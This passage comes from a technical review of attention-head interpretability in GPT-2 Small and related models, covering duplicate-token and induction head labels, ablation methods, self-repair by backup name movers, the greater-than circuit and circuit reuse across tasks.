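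The cause of the original curve is still unknown. Balogh attributes it to the length of the sequence, but L3H0 stayed at 100% in a second control that kept 50 distinct tokens and varied the length from 55 to 200. Neither the length nor the number of distinct tokens changes the rate by itself.

Other evidence supports the older label. Wang and colleagues found L3H0 among the three highest scorers for duplicate tokens on random text, as did Yamagiwa and colleagues, but Balogh ranks it 50th of 144. Such a large gap probably means that the tests measure different things or that one contains an error. L3H0's causal effect also fits the label. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the name circuit, after removing the other two duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell from 1.05 to 0.60.

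### A perfect fit to five points

Balogh's strongest-sounding result is that L1H11's false-positive rates fit the Bloom filter formula with $R^2 = 1.0$, meaning the curve accounts for all of the variation. The fit uses five points, with rates of 62.7% at 5 distinct tokens, 97.3% at 20, and 100% at 50, 100 and 180. Any curve that levels off at 100% by 50 tokens will match the last three, which leaves two points to determine the formula's two free parameters.

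Other curves do as well. One with no connection to Bloom filters is

$$p = 1 - e^{-(n/5.1)^{0.94}}$$

which gives 62.5% and 97.3% for the first two points and more than 99.9% for the rest. The fitted values are also odd for a real filter. They imply an array of about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions, although a filter can't have fewer than one. Balogh acknowledges that five points limit any formal comparison of models and relies more on the general shape, but a rate that rises and then levels off is common to many mechanisms. L3H0's withdrawn curve had fitted the same formula with $R^2 = 0.99$.

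The ablations give little support to the membership label. Replacing the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. If these heads mainly detected repeats, we would expect a larger increase on the sentences with repeats. Balogh concludes that the heads also have broader roles, which fits Kissane and colleagues' estimate that at least 90% of heads have several functions.

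### How the cutoff makes the list

Balogh also counted 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads, none of which were membership testers. Other studies of the same 144 heads give quite different numbers.

| List | Previous-token | Induction | Repeated-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, heads that matter in the name task | 2 | 4 | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues, mainly the highest scorers on random tokens | 10 | 6 | L0H1, L0H5, L3H0 |
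| The same random-token scores with a cutoff of 0.5 | 2 | 5 | L0H5, L3H0 |
| Balogh | 11 | 16 | L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the tests and the cutoffs. Three studies each list three heads that respond to repeated tokens, and only L0H1 is on all three lists. L0H1 is not the clearest case, since it scored only 0.133 on random tokens. The choice of text can matter as much as the cutoff. L1H11 scored no more than 0.045 on random tokens but gave 0.478 of its attention to the first occurrence in Balogh's sentences.

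A longer list of induction heads also includes heads that do something else. If Balogh's test ranks heads in a similar order to Yamagiwa and colleagues' test, Balogh's 16 induction heads include L10H7, which lowers the logit of the token that should come next. Balogh's classes don't overlap, but this is weak evidence that they are natural kinds, because each class has its own test and a cutoff can separate heads that differ only by degree.

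### What the attended tokens leave out

A clear attention pattern can still be hard to explain from the words alone. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so this isn't induction on a repeated token, and a standard induction score would not count it.

Splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features, one in the query and one in the key, showed what the head was matching. The largest contribution came from a query feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit then copied the attended line break, which raised the logit of a line break after "gleam". The head is an induction head that matches rhymes, and other heads in the model similarly match translations,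 antonyms or family relations.

Someone who saw only the attention pattern might have guessed that the head attends to the ends of earlier lines. The feature analysis makes rhyme the better explanation, but replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme would be a more direct test.

In the other case, the head that tends to attend from a country's name to a foreign city also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage described a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head's keys responded to those features.

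Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country. The attention on "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast" and fell to 0.08 with "Zambia". The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries raises the attention but doesn't explain why Ivory Coast raised it so much. The swap also tests only the query. Confirming the role of the Zambia features at "a" would require removing the earlier head's output there and checking whether the attention drops.

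The induction heads in GPT-2 Small rely on an earlier head in the same way, so the token they attend to doesn't explain the match either.

### What would settle a disputed label

Attention patterns are still useful as a source of hypotheses, which is how Kadem and Zheng treat them. Such a hypothesis becomes much stronger once researchers add a control and test what the head writes, as Wang and colleagues did with the copy score for the name movers.

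A better experiment on L3H0 would separately measure its attention to the first token, the current token, the matching token and all other tokens. It would then replace only the earlier copy of a repeated token with an unrelated token. If L3H0 is a duplicate-token head, its attention should move from that position to wherever it goes when there is no match. If it attends to the whole prefix, its attention should change little. Other layer 3 heads would serve as controls. The long-prefix test of L5H1 was designed this way, and its result was much easier to interpret than a count of weights above 0.1.

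The same experiment wouldn't establish that L0H1 or L0H5 is a membership tester, because that label also describes what a head passes to later layers. Balogh treats the value circuit as secondary and doesn't test it. Attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence could convey that the word has appeared, where it appeared, or which word it was. In the name task, the duplicate-token and induction heads together supply the position signal, so at least some of them pass on more than the fact that a name has appeared. Patching L0H1 and L0H5 separately would show whether either of them does.

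## Do direct effects and ablations show which heads matter?

What a head writes doesn't show how much the model depends on it. The name movers have the largest direct effects in favour of the right name, yet GPT-2 Small does the name task almost as well without them. A ranking by ablation could therefore leave out the heads that rank highest by direct effect.

### What a direct effect leaves out

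A head can add directly to the logits only at the position where the model makes its prediction, which is the final "to" in the sentence about Mary and John. The previous-token heads do their work at "went", and the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". What these nine of the circuit's 26 heads write there has exactly zero direct effect, because it reaches the prediction only if a later head moves it to the final position. The four S-inhibition heads write at "to", but they matter mainly because they change the name movers' queries.

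A ranking by direct effect would therefore miss or underrate half the circuit, even though removing only the S-inhibition heads from the circuit almost eliminates the logit difference. Ablation captures these indirect effects because everything downstream responds to the change, but that response can also hide the effect of losing a head.

### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues noticed that each class in their circuit contained several heads with similar functions. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had found all at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

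They then repeated the path patching from every head to the logits, this time in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers. Both negative name movers now did less harm, and L10H7 even pushed the output towards the right name.

The eight heads already behaved in the varied ways described earlier before the ablation, and two of them, L9H0 and L9H7, can't literally have taken over. Both are in layer 9, and no name mover is in an earlier layer, so ablating the name movers doesn't change these two heads' outputs. It can change only the later processing of those outputs.

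Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learns such backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tentatively suggests a similar explanation for its finding that L9H9's self-repair grows when researchers fine-tune the model on the name task. But dropout can't be the whole reason, because self-repair also occurs in Pythia models, which were trained without it.

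### A head worth 2 logits that costs 0.3 to remove

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair as the gap between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In the invented case below, a head adds 2 logits to the right token, and ablating it sets its direct effect to zero.

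| Contribution to the right token's logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A later copy-suppression head | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| A later backup head | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Everything else | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Logit after the final layer norm rescales the sum | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The logit falls by 0.3, so self-repair is −0.3 − (−2.0) = 1.7. The suppression head supplies 0.7 of this, the backup head 0.8 and the layer norm 0.2.

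**Suppression that stops.** If the ablated head was making the prediction that a copy-suppression head acts against, there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters in the name task. They recorded the direct contribution of each later component $c$ to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$) ablating the name movers, and defined its share of the self-repair as

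$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the net change. Components that moved the other way reduce that net change, which makes every positive share larger.

**Backup heads that attend more.** When a name mover copies a name, the backup heads normally attend less to that name. Without the name mover, they attend to it more and raise its logit by copying it. It is unclear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output along the right name's unembedding vector, which carries the prediction itself, and most backup heads hardly changed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Pythia-410M for retrieval heads, which fetch information from the context. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct connections to selected later heads made the copy-suppression heads suppress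 less, but it did not activate the backup heads as full ablation did.

**Layer norm.** A head that favours the right token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the residual stream. The final layer norm's divisor then falls from $S$ to $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. With no other response, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

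For a logit of 10 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term restores 0.2 logits even if no later component changes its output. Across several models, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% and treat the average as a rough indication. The rescaling should matter less in the name task, where researchers measure a difference between two logits, because 2% of the 3.56 difference is only 0.07.

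MLPs also contribute to the repair. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when that head is ablated. A few neurons in the final MLP layer often account for much of the repair, but which neurons do so depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Self-repair is also erratic. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time across a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and found that repair was common but incomplete on average. In the smaller Pythia-410M, they found that repair of the same head could range from almost none on one token to more than the head's original effect on another, where ablating the head improved the prediction. Because repair varies this much, no fixed correction can recover a head's direct effect from an ablation result.

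### Whether later heads react or were already pushing back

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ablation exposes a relation that already operates in the intact model. In their view, nothing switches on when a head fails, although the word "backup" suggests otherwise.

To test this on GPT-2 Small, they used 300 pairs of name sentences in which the two names trade places. They moved the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 by degrees from their values on one sentence towards their values on its partner. A "dose" $\lambda$ records the position: 1 means unchanged, 0 is the midpoint, where the signal distinguishing the two names is gone, and −1 is a complete swap. At each dose they measured how much a later head $r$ contributed to the logit difference. A head that switched on at some level of damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead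 found roughly straight lines,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a constant $\text{own}_r$ and a slope $\gamma_r$. A negative slope means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Of the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that they tested, seven fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest, at −0.89, followed by L11H2 at −0.13. Two backup heads, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no measurable response. L11H10 gave a curve, which became a line once the researchers also controlled L10H7, the head through which it receives much of the signal.

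This is convincing for L10H7 and agrees with the account of copy suppression. It is less convincing for the backup heads because their slopes are small. The lines rest on three fitted doses and two in between, so another smooth curve might fit as well. A head with a negative slope also doesn't necessarily suppress the right name. L10H0 is a name mover with a negative slope, and it may just be adding less than it would if the other heads were absent.

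### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The replacement value can also change which head looks more important. Resampled ablation, which Rushing and Nanda mostly used, replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. Suppose head A writes almost the same thing on every prompt and head B writes something different on each. The invented numbers are each head's contribution to the correct token's logit, ignoring any response from later components.

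| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution on this prompt | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average contribution over the reference set | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Contribution on the resampled text | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Loss under zero ablation | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss under mean ablation | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Loss under resampled ablation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Zero ablation ranks A first and the other two rank B first. Both rankings are correct, because A supplies a constant that the model relies on and B supplies the information specific to this prompt.

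The ablation methods also cause different amounts of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda studied L11H2 in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The layer norm amplified the remaining logits on 91% of these tokens under resampled ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Only the layer norm could have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

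Mean ablation has a less obvious problem, which is that replacing a head's output with an average can push the signal beyond either natural value instead of removing it. On the dose scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation gives both L9H6 and L9H9 a median dose of about zero, as it should. But the dose for L9H6 falls outside the natural range of −1 to 1 for 40% of the sentence pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. Some of these doses may be large only because the two natural values were close together, which makes the unit small.

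### Five heads that passed most of the controls

An ablation can also fail because the code removes the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an example while auditing a program for GPT-2 Small. In the model's code, each head has its own 64 numbers only until the layer's output matrix mixes all 12 heads. The program set 64 numbers to zero after this step, so it removed part of the layer's combined output instead of one head's.

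Huang tested whether this mattered using prompts of the form "A B C D. A B C", where each letter stands for a common word and the right continuation is D. The effects of the faulty and correct ablations were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads (r = 0.057), and no head ranked in the top five for both.

Huang measured these effects using the log-probability of the right answer, because it can change even when accuracy changes little or not at all. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so a head could reduce the model's confidence without changing many answers. On a comparison task, adding two numbers up to 20, the model got none right, so its accuracy couldn't fall.

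Huang used half of the 200 copying prompts to pick the five heads with the largest effects under correct zero ablation, and the other half to test them. As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five.

| Heads | Average loss of log-probability on the held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random sets | 0.029 |
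| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 |

A loss of 0.412 cuts the right word's probability by about a third. No control set did as much damage, but this test was easier to pass than it seems. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so the top five from one half were almost certain to do more damage than random heads on the other.

The harder test was whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. Ablating them also hurt arithmetic. It hurt copying more, by 0.139, a difference that 7.8% of random sets would match. With 500 prompts, the difference fell to 0.056, which 27% of random sets would match. Arithmetic is a weak comparison because the model can't do it at all. A task that GPT-2 Small does well without copying would have been a better one.

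The five heads are L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. None of them is on the list of induction heads from random-token tests, although the prompts call for induction. Several induction heads can perform the same function, so ablating one may have little effect, whereas zeroing a head in the first layer can disrupt all later computation. This redundancy fits Richard Wang's finding that ablating five induction heads together removed most of the copying on random tokens. Huang doesn't claim that the chosen five carry out induction, and the result illustrates why a large ablation effect doesn't establish a head's function.

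### Predicting an ablation's effect and choosing one

If one head's importance depends on which others are present, adding up single-head effects should poorly predict the effect of ablating several heads together. Erramilli tested this in *ObserverBench* with 13 heads: the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers. In each trial, Erramilli mean-ablated several of them at the final word and recorded how far the logit difference fell.

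After fitting on 160 combinations of missing heads, a model that gave each head its own fixed effect predicted the average effect of new combinations with an error of 0.486 logits. A model that used only the number of missing heads in each class did slightly better, at 0.473. Letting the effect of missing name movers depend on how many negative name movers were also missing reduced the error to 0.394. The published classes thus have some predictive value, and the interaction is what we would expect from copy suppression. Erramilli cautions that this pair of classes isn't a unique explanation, since adding the other pairs did equally well.

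Better predictions did not lead to better choices. Suppose someone wants to lower the logit difference by exactly 1. One ablation lowers it by 1 on every prompt, and another by 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. Their average effects are equal, but the second always misses by 1. If $Y_i$ is the effect on prompt $i$, $\mu$ its average and $t$ the target, then

$$\text{average miss} = |\mu - t| + J$$

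where $J \ge 0$ is the extra error due to variation between prompts. The models with interactions chose ablations with averages closer to the target than the single-head model did, but the effects varied more, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Even someone who knew every average exactly would have picked the best ablation in only 3 of 30 cases.

Erramilli then fitted a model to the average miss itself. On 512 new prompts with a target of 1, its choices missed by 0.891, compared with 1.093 for a model of the average effect and 1.000 for leaving GPT-2 Small alone. But with a target of 0.5, its choices were 46% worse than doing nothing. Erramilli had chosen the target of 1 after a pilot study suggested it would work, so the gain over doing nothing may not be typical. More generally, an average ablation effect used to rank heads can poorly describe the effect on most of the prompts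 it was averaged over.

### What a claim of importance needs

The claim "L9H9 matters for the name task" is too vague to test. It has to specify whether it concerns the head's direct effect or the model's performance without the head, which prompts were used, and what replaced the head's output. In the invented case above, 2.0 correctly describes how much the head contributes, and 0.3 correctly describes how well the model performs without it.

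Deciding which heads belong in a circuit often doesn't require knowing the exact size of each head's effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair seldom causes them to be left out, though it can change the result for borderline heads. They suggest holding the layer norm's divisor fixed, patching single paths or avoiding zero ablation.

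Where backups are likely, ablating heads one at a time isn't enough. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads whose own ablation effect grows once the primary heads are gone. It checks each candidate by ablating the primary heads again with the candidate frozen at its original output, which shows how much the candidate's response had been helping. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, which covered name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. Since the tests included induction heads, Rushing and Nanda's impression that these heads don't undergo self-repair may be wrong.

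To show that a head matters for one task in particular, researchers also need to test it on a second task that the model can do, compare it with control heads, and use prompts that weren't used to choose the head. If ablating a head has only a small effect, they need to repeat the ablation with the later components frozen before calling the head unimportant.

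## Does a head keep its role on other prompts and tasks?

L7H9 has two published descriptions. Wang and colleagues called it an S-inhibition head because it turns the name movers away from the repeated name. But the top SAE features that Kissane and colleagues credited to it mostly concern reasons and justifications. Other heads from the name task also have a second description:

| Head | Role in the name task | What its top SAE features have in common |
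|---|---|---|
| L7H9 | S-inhibition head | Reasons and justifications, such as "because" |
| L9H9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | Capital-letter completions |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up" or "hard" |

The two descriptions of L9H9 agree, and a single behaviour may explain those of L10H10. In the 2019 survey of attention patterns, L10H10's most extreme case was attention from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates. Names and acronyms both have capital letters, so a head that copies from capitalised words could produce all three results. This is a guess, but copy suppression similarly explained results for L10H7 that had looked unrelated.

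L10H6 is harder to judge. It might handle words for people in general, since titles often come just before names. But predicting a title isn't the same as copying a name, and the label "official titles" doesn't show whether the head copies titles from earlier in the text. Neither L7H9 nor L10H1 has an obvious description that covers both columns.

Even so, the mismatch doesn't prove that L7H9 does two jobs. The inspection ranked features by how much of each comes from one head. L7H3, in the same layer, is also an S-inhibition head. A feature that comes from both heads ranks lower for L7H9 than one that comes from L7H9 alone, so it could easily fall outside the top ten. Experiments that change the prompt or the task give better evidence.

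### Induction heads as pointers

In the name task, L5H5 and L6H9 help the model locate the first "John" rather than predict the next token. Wang and colleagues left open how this works. The two heads may do exactly what they normally do, while later heads use their output differently.

Suppose a sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", then repeats "John" and ends with "to". At the second "John", an induction head attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and", and copies it. If the sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" instead, the head copies "went". Neither word is the answer, "Mary", but the copied word shows whether John was named first ("and") or second ("went"). The S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", so they could read this information there and pass it to the name movers.

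This would explain why the position signal depends mainly on the word "and", as Kissane and colleagues found. But the explanation is untested, and it can't be complete, because the duplicate-token heads supply part of the signal without attending to "and" or "went". One could test it directly by removing only the copied word from the output of L5H5 and L6H9 and checking whether the name movers still favour "Mary".

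If the explanation is right, "induction head" is still a good description of how these heads attend and what they write, and the only mistake is to assume that their output serves to predict the next token.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

According to the published account of the name task, GPT-2 Small rules out whichever name occurs twice, so a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the model ranked the wrong name higher only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

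The effect went in the predicted direction, but the model still preferred the right name more than three times out of four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues investigated how in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used prompts with one or two extra mentions of "Mary" and measured the logit difference for the full model, the original 26-head circuit, and that circuit with added connections.

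| Extra mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| One | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the altered prompts, which is a bad sign because a circuit should explain the model's behavior. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers test circuits. Mean ablation removes every connection outside the circuit, and the original circuit includes the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". The signal that "Mary" is also repeated is lost, so the S-inhibition heads suppress only the wrong answer, and the test itself pushes the circuit toward the right name.

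The difference is clearest in L8H6, which attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but attends much more to "John" in the isolated circuit. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John" in both cases, which may be why the full model still tends to answer correctly.

To match the model's behaviour more closely, Nainani and colleagues restored the connections that start at the extra mentions of "Mary". This added 10 connections to the original 110 when the prompt had one extra mention, and 20 when it had two. The enlarged circuits kept all 26 heads and recovered a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference.

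That all 26 heads stayed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they also repeated the path patching on the new prompts and again found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, which is good evidence that these heads keep their roles when the sentence changes. It also suggests that the "S" in "S-inhibition", which stands for the subject's name, is too narrow. The heads can act against either repeated name, and Nainani and colleagues call them "inhibition heads".

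They also proposed that L2H2, one of the circuit's previous-token heads, helps the model choose which repeated name to reject. From the words that follow the names, L4H11 attends equally to both names, but L2H2 attends much more to whichever name comes first. The model also did better when "Mary" came first. However, if L2H2 marks "Mary" more strongly, the induction heads should detect the repeated "Mary" more easily, which should make the model's answer worse. The attention pattern shows that L2H2 isn't a uniform previous-token head, but the evidence that it helps the model choose between the names is weak.

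### Predicting a later year

A new sentence about Mary and John is still the same task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how the same model handles a different one. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so a sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of valid numbers minus the total probability of invalid ones:

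$$\sum_{y > 32} p_y - \sum_{y \le 32} p_y$$

Across 10,000 prompts with different nouns and years, the average score was 0.817. Path patching identified seven heads: L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1. The heads attend from the final "17" to "32", and their output raises the logit of "32" more than that of any other token. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of numbers above 32, and the one in layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years.

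Hanna and colleagues tested this circuit by feeding everything outside it inputs from prompts whose starting year ended in 01, and the score fell only to 0.727. When they fed those inputs to the circuit instead, the score fell to −0.366. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists an eighth head, L6H1. With only the listed heads and all the MLPs running, GPT-2 Small still gave a valid year in 98.9% of cases. Haklay and colleagues were still using the published roles in 2026.

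The first four heads in this circuit are also the four highest scorers on the random-token induction test, and they perform induction here too. "17" occurs twice in the prompt, "32" follows the first occurrence, and the heads attend to "32" and raise its logit. Predicting "32" would be wrong, but the MLPs turn it into a preference for larger numbers. The same operation therefore appears on random tokens, in the name task and in the year task, but later components use the result differently.

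L5H5 and L6H9 are in both circuits, but L5H1 is only in the year circuit. The work on long-prefix induction could explain this difference. L5H1 needs a match of at least two tokens, which the year prompt provides because "the year 17" occurs twice. In the sentence about Mary and John, only one token matches, because the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma. Given L5H1's behaviour on random tokens, we would therefore expect it to be absent from the name circuit. The same argument doesn't explain why L7H10 is absent.

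Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts with numbers:

| Prompt | What GPT-2 Small predicts | Components involved |
|---|---|---|
| A war that started in 1732 and ended in 17… | A later year | The same circuit, which keeps 98.8% of performance |
| A price range from 1732 to 17… | A larger number | The same circuit, which keeps 88.9% |
| A rising list of years | A later year | The same circuit keeps 67.8%, or 90.3% with two more heads and another MLP |
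| A war that ended in 1732 and started in 17… | A later year, which is wrong | The same circuit |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 | Entirely different heads and MLPs |

The circuit operates even when it gives a wrong answer about the war that ended in 1732, so it is probably activated by the form of the text rather than the need for a larger number. The last row is harder to explain. "17" repeats there too, and the prediction of 32 looks like plain induction, but Hanna and colleagues found that other components produced it. A label describing what a head does when active doesn't necessarily predict which prompts will activate it.

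*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) compared how GPT-2 Small continues numerals, number words and months, placing the items in sentences such as "Grant was born in April. Madison was born in". The altered prompts replace only the sequence items with random ones of a similar type. This design helps to separate a head's operation from the vocabulary of one task. If a head matters for all three kinds of sequence, a label tied to numerals or months would be too narrow for it.

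### Repairing one task with heads from another

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested reuse in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They compared the name task with one about coloured objects, which GPT-2 Small does poorly. Each coloured-objects prompt begins with a solved example. It might then list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil.

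The researchers traced both tasks by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and late heads copy an answer from the context. The circuits differ mainly between these steps. In the name task, the output of three inhibition heads steers the late heads away from one of the names. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the question, and their output steers the late heads towards a particular object. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left it at about 50%.

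GPT-2 Medium normally chose the right colour in only 49.6% of cases, though it always chose one of the three. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours and so didn't help exclude the wrong ones. The researchers therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative name mover L19H1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
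|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Changing all four heads introduced no new mistakes. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because choosing which colours the heads should attend to requires knowing the right answer. The gain from L19H1 is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more interesting, because they mainly work by changing where other heads attend. The copying heads did attend less to the wrong colours after the intervention, so the connection between inhibition and copying heads that researchers found with names also works with colours.

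The 78% overlap may not be typical of two tasks, because Merullo and his co-authors chose the colour task expecting it to need similar steps to the name task. They also acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They contrast this pair with the year task, which they say shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the name task in GPT-2 Small. That is overstated, because L5H5 and L6H9 are in both circuits. The contrast is still partly right, because the other five heads in the year circuit are not in the name circuit.

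### A small model and a larger one

Model size may also affect whether heads keep their roles. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", which means food after "marinated" and an animal after "friendly". They compared a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 24 heads to one with 410 million parameters and 384 heads.

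In the smaller model, two heads in the third layer attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. The stronger one gave that word 0.76 of its attention on average. Rivière and Trott then inserted words between the adjective and the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The stronger head attended mainly to "of", so it depended largely on position. The other head still attended to "friendly". When the word that settled the meaning was a verb or a noun instead of an adjective, mostly different heads attended to it.

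The larger model had several heads that attended to the relevant word despite both kinds of change. Rivière and Trott suggest that larger models have room for more abstract heads. That may be right, but the comparison involves only two models, and a few heads are more likely to pass every test in a set of 384 than in a set of 24.

Ablation gave the opposite ranking. Disabling the heads with less general attention patterns did more damage. The researchers disabled the selected heads by setting their query and key weights to zero, then measured how well the model's internal representations predicted human judgements of meaning. The damage was about 30 times greater in the smaller model. In the larger one, it disappeared by the final layers, perhaps because other heads do similar work. The ablations used only the original sentences, so they don't show whether the robust heads also matter on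 the altered ones.

GPT-2 Small is between these two models in size, but it belongs to a different model family, so we can't infer from its size how robust its heads are. The evidence about its own heads is mixed.

### Which labels carry over

On balance, the evidence suggests that heads perform operations that are reused across tasks, rather than each serving a single task. On both random tokens and years, the strongest induction heads match a repeated token and attend to the token that followed it earlier. Two of them also do this in the name task. In GPT-2 Medium, inhibition heads steer copying heads away from colours as well as names. Labels that describe such an operation apply to other tasks better than labels that describe its use, such as predicting the next token or finding the indirect object.

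But this evidence comes mostly from a few heads that are easy to interpret, and researchers chose several of the new prompts because they resembled the old ones. L7H9's reuse across sentences with names doesn't explain its features about reasons and justifications. The head could be a general inhibition head that happens to be active in explanations, or it could have an unrelated second function.

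To decide between these, a researcher could collect passages of ordinary text in which L7H9 attends strongly to one earlier word, including passages that give reasons and passages without repeated names. They would then replace L7H9's output with its average, but only along the paths to the queries of later copying heads, such as L9H6 and L9H9, and use other layer 7 heads as controls. If L7H9 is a general inhibition head, this should make the copying heads attend more to that earlier word, whatever the passage is about. If this happens only where a name repeats, "S-inhibition" describes a role specific to that kind of text. The researcher would then have to patch the remaining paths to find out what L7H9 contributes to explanations.

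## Using head labels to narrow the search for a circuit

Any subset of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads could be the circuit for a new task, and there are $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. The number grows if the researcher also has to find the token position at which each head acts, since a 13-token prompt has 1,872 head-position pairs. It grows again if the researcher has to find which connections between components matter. The model has 32,491 connections if each head has separate query, key and value inputs and every input can read from all earlier components. No one can test all the combinations, so researchers work backwards from the output, a few connections at a time. They can use labels from earlier studies to decide where to look first.

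### A search on a new task

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 Small completes a surname. The prompt is "Yesterday Anna Reed met Tom Clark. A reporter later spoke to Anna", and the right continuation is "Reed".

The researcher writes many such prompts with different names, checks that each name is a single token, and sets half the prompts aside for the final test. The measure is the logit of "Reed" minus the logit of "Clark". There is no behaviour to explain unless the model reliably prefers the right surname.

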